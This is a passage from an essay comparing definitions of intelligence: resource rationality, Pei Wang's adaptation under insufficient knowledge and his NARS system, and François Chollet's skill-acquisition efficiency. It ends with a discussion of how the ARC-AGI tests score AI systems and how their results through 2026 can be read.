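Subtraction avoids the bias towards small systems, but it requires a price that puts thinking and achievement in the same units, and that price can determine which system ranks highest. Large is the best of the three delivery programs when an hour of computing costs less than 75 cents, Medium is best from there to about $4.74, and Small is best from there to $10. Above $10, the company should not run any of them. A fall in the price of electricity could therefore make Large the most intelligent program, even if the code stayed the same. A company should choose software this way, but it is strange for a program's intelligence to depend on the price of electricity.

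A ratio avoids this problem if there is only one resource, because halving the price of computing doubles all three ratios and doesn't change their order. But if one program uses more time and another uses more memory, somebody has to decide how much memory is equivalent to an hour of computing time.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that the cost depends on the agent's situation, because it is the value of what the agent could otherwise be doing. In some tasks, we can calculate this value. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) explains that when an agent is trying to earn as much as possible per hour, an hour of thinking costs what the agent earns in an average hour.

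If the delivery company had an endless supply of jobs like Small's, each hour of computing could earn $10, so that would be its price. At that price Small breaks even, Medium loses $100 and Large loses $470, so subtracting ranks them in the same order as dividing. Dividing is therefore reasonable for an agent that can repeat a small success as often as it likes, but misleading for a company that has only one set of routes to plan.

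Chess players want to win the game, not to earn points per minute, so the average rate can't be used to value their time. Russek and colleagues instead studied how people spent their time in about 12.5 million online games. For each position, they used a chess engine to estimate the benefit of thinking, measured as the difference in winning chances between the move a deep search found best and the move that looked best at a glance. They compared this benefit with how long the player took.

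As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, players thought for 0.67 seconds longer in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds longer in 600-second games, about 1.1% of the starting time in both cases. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. Players also took longer when their first idea turned out to be right but they could not have been sure of it in advance, as they would if they were responding to the expected benefit.

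Russek and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed a cost of computation without measuring it. They measured the cost to players of spending time in these games, and a simple model based on that cost reproduced the general pattern. This is good evidence that people think more where thinking is worth more, and that researchers can sometimes measure this cost independently. It doesn't show that the players spent the right amount of time.

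### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

If a theorist can choose the costs freely, subtraction can justify any behaviour by assigning a low cost to what the person did and a high cost to everything better. The information version is just as flexible. For example, if β is 1 and we give an option worth 1 a default probability of 4%, then choosing an option worth 0 over it about nine times out of ten is optimal under the formula.

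Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article raised versions of this worry. Christopher Bates and colleagues warned of "just-so" theorizing and proposed that all models use the same kind of limit, on how much information a system can carry. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford observed that existing models differ widely. Some models set a hard limit on a resource, while others let the agent use more at a rising cost, and the two kinds of model predict different responses when the environment changes.

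Lieder and Griffiths rejected using a single kind of limit, because limited time is different from limited memory, but agreed that researchers need a more principled way to identify limits. Their main reply was that theorists must base the costs they assume on evidence or test them. One way to do this is to set the costs in an experiment, as Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) did in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*. They studied anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess, and varied the cost of time and the cost of errors separately. People adjusted their guesses less when time was costly and more when errors were costly, as the theory predicts.

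A theory can also predict behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers used a computer to derive the best strategies for choosing between bets when looking up each payoff takes effort. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, the computer produced an unfamiliar strategy. A person using it checks only what each bet pays if the likely outcome occurs, and takes the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found people using this strategy in just those conditions. This result is harder to dismiss as an explanation invented to fit known behaviour, because the researchers derived the strategy before anyone had observed people using it.

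The theory can also fail. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy allows. But the method lets researchers respond to a failure by revising their assumptions about the task or the mind, and it isn't always clear when they should stop.

The size-weight illusion is a good test of this. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described an experiment in which people lifted a 250-gram box alone, then together with two 30-gram boxes, and felt that the single box was heavier than all three. They argued that no shortage of mental resources could explain such an impossible judgement. Lieder and Griffiths answered with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, pull both estimates towards what they expect, and multiply them. The model produces the illusion, but Lieder and Griffiths built it after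 learning the result, so it shows only that a rational explanation is possible.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, asks researchers to separate resource-rational analysis as a method from the claim that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths agree, and say that the method's successes prove only that it is useful. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to generate hypotheses in psychology. But a definition of intelligence must also let us conclude that an agent did badly, so to use resource rationality as one, we would have to fix the goals and costs before observing the agent.

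Even then, the result might not match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin, two other commentators, report that six- and seven-year-olds were as good as adults at combining what they had learned with what they saw, when the task was simple enough. They suggest that young children fail at harder versions because their mental resources are immature, not because they use them badly. If so, a seven-year-old can be as resource-rational as an adult but solve far fewer problems.

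## Adapting when knowledge and resources are insufficient

Wang defines an information-processing system as intelligent if it can adapt to its environment despite having insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition is for systems that often have no idea what resources thinking will use or how much it will help, and so can't weigh one against the other.

Wang arrived at this definition by considering what conventional computing can't do. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer decides which output is correct for each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm whenever the problem comes up. That doesn't work if nobody can say what the correct output is, as with choosing a career, or if nobody knows an algorithm, or if the algorithm takes too long, as with perfect chess. People deal with such problems every day, imperfectly but well enough to get by, and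 Wang thinks "intelligence" ought to mean this ability.

### Finite, busy and open to anything

Wang assumes that an intelligent system is finite, works in real time and is open to new tasks. A night receptionist at a hotel works under all three conditions.

Being finite means the system's speed and memory stay roughly constant over any given period, so it has to manage them. The receptionist can't hold two phone conversations at once or remember every guest. Since every physical system is finite, this condition mainly excludes theoretical models such as AIXI.

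Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and that answers become less useful the longer they take. A guest may ask for a taxi while the receptionist is checking in somebody else, and the taxi is useless if it comes after the guest's flight has left.

Openness means that nobody restricts what the system may be told or asked to do, as long as the message is in a form it can take in. For example, a receptionist who speaks only English can't help someone who speaks only Korean, but any request in English is allowed, however unusual. The system must respond reasonably when a task is beyond its skills or when new information contradicts its beliefs, though it doesn't have to succeed at every task.

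Wang says "insufficient" because "limited" is too weak. Knowledge is sufficient for a problem if the system knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and resources are sufficient if the system has enough time and memory to run that procedure. A pocket calculator has very limited memory, but it has enough for every sum that fits on its display. Wang points out that a system can cope with limits trivially by accepting only the tasks it can already do, and his third condition rules this out. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, for example, is finite and has deadlines to meet, but it receives only letters.

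Wang's assumption that knowledge and resources are insufficient applies when a system starts a task, so the system can still go on to complete it. A receptionist who finds the parrot vet on the fourth call knows whom to ring next time, but didn't know beforehand. The assumption also describes the system's overall situation, so it doesn't have to hold for every task. The receptionist already knows enough to hand over a room key, and Wang doesn't think such tasks require intelligence.

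*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024), a restatement by one of Wang's co-authors at Temple University, goes back to the word "limited" so that the definition includes ordinary machine learning, in which a program improves at one prescribed problem by training on data. Xu defines *general* intelligence by adding that the environment must be open, meaning that it can change fundamentally and sets no boundary on which problems may come up. Knowledge and resources are bound to be insufficient when resources are limited and the environment is open, so Xu's general intelligence is almost the same as Wang's intelligence. Xu and Wang disagree largely about whether a program that learns to solve only one prescribed problem should be called intelligent.

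### Trying to adapt

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system uses its past experience to predict the future and stretches its limited resources to meet unlimited demands. This happens within a single system's lifetime. Wang doesn't count evolution, which adapts a species, because mutations occur regardless of experience.

Wang also says that adaptation is the attempt to adjust, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a student prepares for an exam by working through ten years of past papers, and the examiners then change the syllabus. The student may do worse than a classmate who read the textbook at random. Wang would still call the preparation adaptive, because he judges an adjustment by the experience the system had at the time. When a system's future is unrestricted, nothing guarantees that it will resemble the past, or even that it will do so with a particular probability. The system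 can only act as if there will be some resemblance and correct itself later.

Wang calls the resulting standard *relative rationality*, which means getting the best result the available knowledge and resources allow. This resembles bounded optimality, and Wang credits both Simon and Russell with moving in the same direction. But Russell and Subramanian choose the best of a given set of programs, using known probabilities for the environments. A system under Wang's assumption has no such probabilities and must build a new procedure for each problem under unpredictable time pressure. It always ignores some possibilities known to be relevant, so it may always have missed a better solution.

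This leaves "best" without an exact meaning. An observer can check whether a system follows Wang's principles for using evidence and dividing effort, but no formula measures how close the system came to the best it could have done. Russell and Subramanian, by contrast, can write down the quantity that their ideal program maximizes.

### Why a fixed ability doesn't count

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Most people would say instead that it is being unable to solve problems. Under Wang's definition, a program that plays perfect chess but never changes how it plays has no intelligence, while a beginner who learns from each defeat has some intelligence.

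Wang accepts that a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient where little changes, and he advises against using his own system for any job that already has a good special-purpose design. Intelligence in his sense is one way of solving problems, and is worth using only under certain conditions.

IQ tests show why he separates ability from intelligence. A test is a fixed set of problems, so it directly measures only what someone can already do. A person's score is also some evidence of how well they learn, because people start life with similar abilities and those who solve more problems have probably learnt better. This inference fails for computers, since a programmer can build a machine that does well on the test but can't learn.

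Xu applies the same rule to machine learning and concludes that a typical system is intelligent while it trains and stops being intelligent when it is merely used. A network that beats every human player would therefore lose its intelligence when its developers stopped training it, though it would play as well as before. The rule is harder to apply to a language model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation even if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Its ability is fixed if we look at the weights, but not if we look at what the model does with its recent experience. Wang's emphasis on how behaviour depends on experience seems to favour the second view.

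### A reasoning system built on the definition

Wang requires a working definition of intelligence to guide people who build AI systems, and his own has guided the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) since the early 1990s. NARS reasons by applying rules of inference to its beliefs. It is "non-axiomatic" because it can revise any of its beliefs about the world. Its designers build in the grammar, the rules of inference and the routines that control them, and the system learns nearly everything else from experience.

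NARS runs on a computer, so it must follow algorithms at some level. Wang gives it algorithms only for single steps of reasoning. The system combines these steps as it runs, depending on the current problem and the beliefs it happens to retrieve. Someone could record the sequence afterwards and call it an algorithm, but it may never occur again, because the system will have changed.

The coin game shows how it revises a belief. Suppose that NARS has learnt from one friend that two heads came up in 16 of 20 rounds, and from another that they came up in 2 of 10 different rounds. Wang holds that it takes two numbers to measure the support for a belief, as the annotated list *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* puts it. The first is the frequency, or the share of the evidence that is positive. The second is the confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is. If *w* is the number of observations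 and *w*⁺ the number of positive ones, then

frequency = *w*⁺/*w* and confidence = *w*/(*w* + *k*)

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. To combine two beliefs that come from separate evidence, the system adds the counts.

| | Rounds with two heads | All rounds | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Second friend | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Combined | 18 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

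The combined frequency is closer to the first friend's figure because that friend watched twice as many rounds. The confidence rises even though the friends disagree, since it measures only the amount of evidence. It can never reach 1, so another observation can always change the belief. After 30 rounds, one more can move the frequency only to between 18/31 and 19/31, or 0.58 and 0.61. After just one round, a second could have moved it by 0.5. If both friends had watched the same rounds, adding the counts would use the same evidence twice, so NARS would keep the better-supported belief instead.

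A Bayesian statistician who had kept both tallies could add them in the same way, so this example doesn't prove that NARS needs its own logic. Wang's case for a separate logic depends more on the period before the tallies are added, when the system holds two inconsistent beliefs. Ordinary probability theory allows only one probability for the same event given the same information. Wang thinks a finite system can't guarantee such consistency across all its beliefs, so NARS tolerates contradictions and removes them as it finds them.

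NARS comes across pieces of evidence at unpredictable times because it is always working on many tasks. New tasks arrive from outside and from its own reasoning, and it can't follow any of them to its logical end, so it gives each a priority based on experience and divides its effort accordingly. If somebody asks about the coins when NARS has many urgent tasks, it may find only the first friend's tally and answer 0.8. If asked again later, it may have combined the tallies and answer 0.6. Wang holds that both answers can be right, each being the best the system could do at the time, whereas a conventional program that gave two answers to the same question would have a bug.

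Wang adds that attention, forgetting and the association of ideas emerge from this division of effort, without a separate program for each. NARS also reproduces several biases that psychologists have found in human reasoning. He concludes that these biases are unavoidable when knowledge and resources are insufficient, and that psychologists were wrong to judge people by classical logic and probability theory. But as with the resource-rational models, reproducing a bias shows only that a limited reasoner could have it for good reasons.

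Researchers have tried NARS on medical diagnosis, on detecting anomalies in city data with Cisco, and on collision warnings for drivers with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Cisco and NASA projects combined it with other techniques, so they provide little evidence of what it can do alone. Work on NARS continues. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second edition of the book that sets out the logic (2025), a joint paper with Xu on spatial sense and objects (2025), and a book in Chinese whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation* (2026). Three decades of work on one design is good evidence that the definition is fruitful in Wang's sense of giving builders guidance, but it isn't evidence that the design leads to general intelligence.

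### Agreement and objections

Wang's definition has unusual consequences, but 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with it in a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis. Agreeing with it doesn't mean rejecting other definitions, and someone could find it appealing without accepting that a perfect chess program has no intelligence.

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Laird's commentary in a special issue with many other commentaries and a response from Wang. Wang had already answered several of the objections in his original article.

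Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, calls Wang's definition perfectly fine as "a" definition but rejects it as "the" definition. Stone objects that it fails Wang's own test of exactness, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to know what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. Wang had written that even a formal definition needs interpretation when someone applies it. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because much of the definition's meaning comes from the three conditions, which the one-sentence version omits.

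Stone's larger worry is that a narrow definition lets its supporters dictate what counts as AI. His commentary instead describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. Wang could accept this as a description of the field, since he grants that each working definition has value and that no single one is correct. But it would give the builders of NARS almost no guidance, though Stone denies that AI is one thing for anyone to build.

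*Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) objects to the word "adaptation", since sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by evolution. Wang's article excludes both, because sand doesn't process information and evolution doesn't learn within a lifetime, but his definition alone does not. Thórisson, who was one of the issue's editors and has written papers with Wang, proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or somebody else can add any restriction to how it adapts. A person can be told to wash the dishes without breaking them, before noon, or both, but nobody can give evolution such instructions. Wang's openness to any task arguably covers these instructions already. Thórisson's phrase makes them explicit and adds that an intelligent agent can invent its own restrictions when its goals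 conflict.

Thórisson otherwise calls the definition the most important one yet proposed. On this reading, its main merit is that it identifies intelligence with creating new programs rather than running existing ones. If programmers found the solution and the machine only carries it out, the intelligence belongs to the programmers, which would explain why people stop calling a technique "AI" once it works.

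Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, keeps McCarthy's definition and again makes having a goal depend on the observer. The owner of a thermostat thinks of it as trying to keep the room warm, while the person repairing it thinks of its wiring. Wang's definition doesn't depend on the observer because it is based on how the system changes, which Sutton's approach lets us ignore. Under Wang's definition, a thermostat that always responds in the same way has a fixed ability, whoever observes it.

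### Should success count?

Sutton's approach makes success central, as does the definition by Legg, another of the commentators. Legg and Hutter had argued that only success counts, however much computation it takes. Wang rejects this view and their assumptions about the environment. He thinks success alone fits ordinary usage badly, since people don't usually call a program intelligent for trying every possibility, even if it always finds the right answer.

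Crosby and Shevlin (2020) make a more moderate case in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They agree that success isn't enough for intelligence. Nematode worms and shellfish, which they call Resilient Idiots, thrive because their goals are simple and their surroundings stable. But Crosby and Shevlin argue that Wang's definition excludes two kinds of system that seem intelligent because of what they can do.

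The Resilient Expert is a system with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short. A bee, for example, navigates by landmarks and the position of the sun. When clouds hide the sun, it uses the polarization of the light, and it also tracks its own speed and direction. It rarely lacks what it needs to navigate, yet Crosby and Shevlin consider this toolkit a mark of intelligence. An example of the Fragile Genius is a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably buy food or even get manuscript paper.

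The composer is the easier case for Wang. No algorithm produces a great symphony, so the composer has to work with insufficient knowledge, and presumably learnt to do so from experience. Being bad at shopping would make the composer less adaptable in that area, but no less intelligent in composing. Crosby and Shevlin add that most people are fragile in this way, since few of us could find food or treat an injury without the help of our culture.

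The Resilient Expert is harder for Wang to answer. He can reply that his assumption concerns the bee's whole life, not just navigation, and that a bee that learns new landmarks is adapting. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and ask us to imagine an expert with abundant knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang has to say that such an expert isn't intelligent. He can say it used to be if it acquired its knowledge by learning, much as Xu says of a trained network. Many people would find it odd to say that a doctor becomes less intelligent by learning enough medicine to stop being surprised.

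Wang leaves out success because it depends partly on luck, as it did for the student whose examiners changed the syllabus. That is a good reason not to judge an agent by a single result, but a weaker reason to ignore results altogether. Suppose a program playing the coin game updates its tally after every round but records each head as a tail. In a sense it is trying to adapt, but it will never get any better. Wang can exclude it because its adjustments don't follow from its experience, but this relies on a standard of good adjustment. The obvious standard is whether the adjustment would help if the future were like the past.

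Xu builds this into the definition by counting a system as adapting only if its performance tends to improve, by some measure, while the environment is relatively stable. The student still counts as adapting, because the preparation would have helped under the old syllabus, but the program with the backwards tally does not. Crosby and Shevlin want a stronger condition that also gives weight to the complexity of the tasks, but Xu's condition answers much of their objection and requires very little change to Wang's definition.

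We still have to consider success when we ask how intelligent a system is. Wang says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganizing it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. These criteria can conflict. Wang (2022) explains in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that we may be able to compare some systems without being able to give each a number, because some pairs can't be ranked or there is no natural unit. Even so, to say that one learner adapts more efficiently than another, we have to know how much each improved, at what, and how much experience it needed.

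## Learning new skills from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill at new tasks from the same built-in knowledge and experience.

### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learnt to do it, but not in Deep Blue, whose engineers programmed its method. He compares such a program to a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. His argument resembles Wang's about IQ tests.

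Few people would object to that. Chollet also makes the bolder claim that training data can do the engineers' job without making the program any more intelligent. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always make the move stored for the situation most similar to the current one. With enough examples, it could beat anybody. But more examples don't improve how it judges similarity, so it still can't handle situations very different from those it has stored.

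His example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first attempt.

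We can't tell from skill alone whether a heavily trained system copes well or badly with novelty, because a developer can increase its skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or data.

### The formula

Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the "skill program" it produces for a task. During training, the system responds to situations, gets feedback and revises the program. The finished program runs on new situations without the system's help, and its skill is its average result. Xu's network that plays superbly after training has stopped would be a skill program, and only the process that produced it could be intelligent.

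In slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in its scope, of

ω × θ × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD*/(*P* + *E*)

The scope contains the tasks that the system can learn and that somebody values. The threshold θ is the skill at which a task counts as solved, and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that gets the system to the threshold, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of that course. A system that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets part of the credit. The threshold reduces the bias towards small systems in Goertzel's ratio, because a system that does almost nothing rarely solves a task.

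The other three terms measure information in units of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose this program is 100 bits long.

*P* stands for priors, the share of the solution built into the system. If the system starts with 20 of the 100 bits, *P* is 0.2. Built-in knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, such as facts about butterflies in a system learning chess, adds almost nothing to *P*.

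*E* is experience, the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system at each step. *P* can't exceed 1, but *E* can, because information that a slow learner fails to absorb still counts as new the next time. In a course of 100 steps, a fast learner that masters the material in ten gains no experience from the other 90, while a slow learner that needs all 100 gains experience from every step.

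*GD* is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution still missing given the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is to label positive numbers "true" and negative numbers "false", but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

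Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and let ω × θ be 1. Both start with priors of 0.2, but the first needs 1.8 units of experience and the second needs 19.8. Adding priors and experience, the first contributes 0.5/2 = 0.25 to its average and the second contributes 0.5/20 = 0.025. The two would tie on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first did ten times as well. The second received 1,980 bits of useful information while learning a 100-bit program, so it must have missed most of that information the first time.

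Strangely, the difficulty term gives no credit for finding a simple pattern that continues to hold. If a learner sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and the answer is 10, the simplest rule works, so the task has no generalization difficulty and solving it adds nothing to the learner's score. A scientist who finds the one short law behind a mass of data also gets no credit if the law keeps holding. Chollet defines difficulty this way because the simplest summary of the past leaves out details that may matter later. That is true, but finding that summary can be very hard, and Legg and Hutter put this ability near the centre of intelligence.

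### What nobody can calculate

*GD*, *P* and *E* all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can find. The exact formula also requires the probability of every possible course of training and an average over a possibly infinite number of tasks. The values ω are a matter of judgement, as Chollet says.

The choice of reference machine matters here too, but less than it does for universal intelligence, because program lengths appear here only in ratios and not as exponents. An extra 50 bits from a change of machine hardly affects these ratios if the shortest solution has 10,000 bits, but affects them a great deal if it has 100.

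Chollet hopes for a computable approximation, and in the meantime recommends a simpler way to compare two systems. We choose tasks that both can learn, fix a level of skill, make sure that both start with similar knowledge, and see which needs less experience to reach that level.

This offers an answer to a question Wang's definition left open, how to compare two learners. Chollet commented on that definition in the special issue that Monett and colleagues edited. Both agree that a fixed ability, however impressive, isn't intelligence. But Wang counts the attempt to adapt, while Chollet gives no credit until the learner reaches the threshold. Wang's definition also includes scarce computing resources, which Chollet's formula leaves out.

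### Why human tasks?

Chollet restricts the scope to tasks that humans can relate to, which Legg and Hutter would consider parochial. He starts from the no-free-lunch theorems. If no learner is better than any other across all possible tasks, then any learner, including a human, can be general only over some range of tasks.

He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably also swims and climbs better than average, so we can speak of general fitness, but that fitness doesn't extend to environments like the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

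The theorems show that we need to choose a range of tasks, or weights for them, but not which ones to choose. Chollet chooses human tasks because they are the only ones we can currently assess meaningfully. This avoids weights that depend on an arbitrary machine, but it makes the measure less useful for an octopus or an extraterrestrial. His formula could be applied to them with a different scope of tasks, but we couldn't compare their scores with ours.

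### The first two ARC tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only "Core Knowledge", a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that some psychologists believe is innate. The small number of examples limits experience, and a secret set of tasks stops developers from building in the answers.

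The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best competition score was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds, and that year's winner scored 24%. AI systems have now nearly solved both tests. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model scored above 90% on both in July 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 tasks in that year's competition, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

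The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that some of this progress came from extensive training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's mapping from numbers to colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. That is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC puzzles before, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on them.

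Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a much smaller system that illustrates the same point. The company's researchers trained a model with 75 million parameters only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the first score would have been a badly misleading measure of general intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

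In 2019 Chollet had already called the puzzle format too limiting. He suggested letting test-takers ask for new examples and get feedback until they could reliably solve the task, then scoring them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to this design.

It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learnt.

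The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They used a rough version of Chollet's mathematics to check that their own games differed enough from each other. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also aimed to reject any non-tutorial level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

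Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished, and this is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it, fewest actions first, and uses the person at or just below the middle as the baseline, such as the third of four or five. Because the ranking leaves out people who gave up, the baseline is usually somewhat better than an average player.

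If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI agent takes *a*, the agent's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio so that agents gain little by trying everything. It gives a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but no game's score can exceed 100%.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. If an agent takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of the first three levels and never finishes the fourth, it scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%, for the game. The final score is the average over all games.

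### From under 1% to 100%

The leading models all scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Within nine months, one had reached 100%, though the result depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups the Foundation now uses. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

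OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Chollet replied that developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not software made for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard arrangement | With reasoning preserved | Source |
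|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported | Faisal |

GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best models now meet that standard for the skills in these games when their reasoning is preserved.

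The Foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas. Chollet's definition hasn't changed, although replacing the tests may look like the habit that Wang criticized, of defining AI as whatever computers can't do yet. The Foundation does say that it is measuring a gap between people and machines that keeps moving, but the definition gives a reason for replacing tests, since a test of learning becomes a test of knowledge once developers have had time to prepare for it.

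### Does the score measure the definition?

The score measures part of the ability to learn new skills from little experience, but it has no term for priors or generalization difficulty. The Foundation tries to control priors by using games that need only Core Knowledge, and it roughly allows for difficulty by giving later levels more weight.

The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of experience. Chollet's *E* measures useful new information, and one move may reveal a whole rule while the next ten only carry a piece across the board. Suppose a level takes 8 moves for somebody who already understands it. A human takes 10 moves, including 2 to explore, and an agent takes 14, including 6 to explore. The agent scores (10/14)², or 51%, although it needed three times as much exploration. The Foundation estimates the shortest solution for each game, so it could subtract that number of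 moves from each total and compare only the extra moves. That would be closer to the definition, but agents also waste moves when they plan badly, and the test is meant to include planning.

The more serious problem is that developers can prepare for the test. The Foundation found that researchers could greatly raise scores by writing software for particular games. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The official leaderboard therefore excludes software made for the test, and the secret games differ from the public ones. The Foundation acknowledges that neither measure stops a developer from training a model on thousands of imitations of the games.

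The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% could therefore reflect better learning, more preparation or both, and the scores alone don't show which. There is other evidence for better learning. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the games draw on the same abilities as AI's recent proofs in mathematics, including planning, memory and exploration. Developers could not have produced those proofs by training on the answers, because nobody had the answers.

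### Does counting actions leave out computation?

An action is a move that affects the game, and reasoning between moves isn't penalized. An agent could simulate a million games before each move without losing points, and AIXI could do all its endless calculations.

Chollet deliberately left computation, time, energy and risk out of the 2019 formula because he thought the efficient use of information was the most useful thing for AI researchers to work on. He suggested that others could add terms for the rest. The Foundation instead reports costs separately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against what it cost to run, and calls the relationship between them a key measure of efficiency. Higher reasoning effort can even lower the total cost. In the standard arrangement, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 at its highest reasoning effort, compared with $48,090 at medium effort, because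 it needed fewer moves to finish at the higher setting.

Counting actions also has a practical advantage. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that a definition becomes inexact if its terms mean different things for people and machines, as "memory" does. A move in a game is the same for both, but nobody knows how to measure a person's thoughts and a computer's calculations on one scale. Actions are therefore convenient to count, though other things are worth counting too.

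### Systems that already know the answer

By Chollet's formula, a system that starts out knowing everything useful gets no credit. If a system has 90 of the solution's 100 bits built in, at most 10 can be missing after training, so *GD* is at most about 0.1. Even if it then learns those 10 bits perfectly, making *P* + *E* equal to 1, it contributes at most 0.1. A system that starts with 20 bits and learns the other 80 equally well could contribute up to 0.8.

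ARC-AGI-3 treats such a system in the opposite way. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The program can do nothing else, and Chollet's formula would score it zero. The benchmark can detect this kind of cheating only by testing on secret games.

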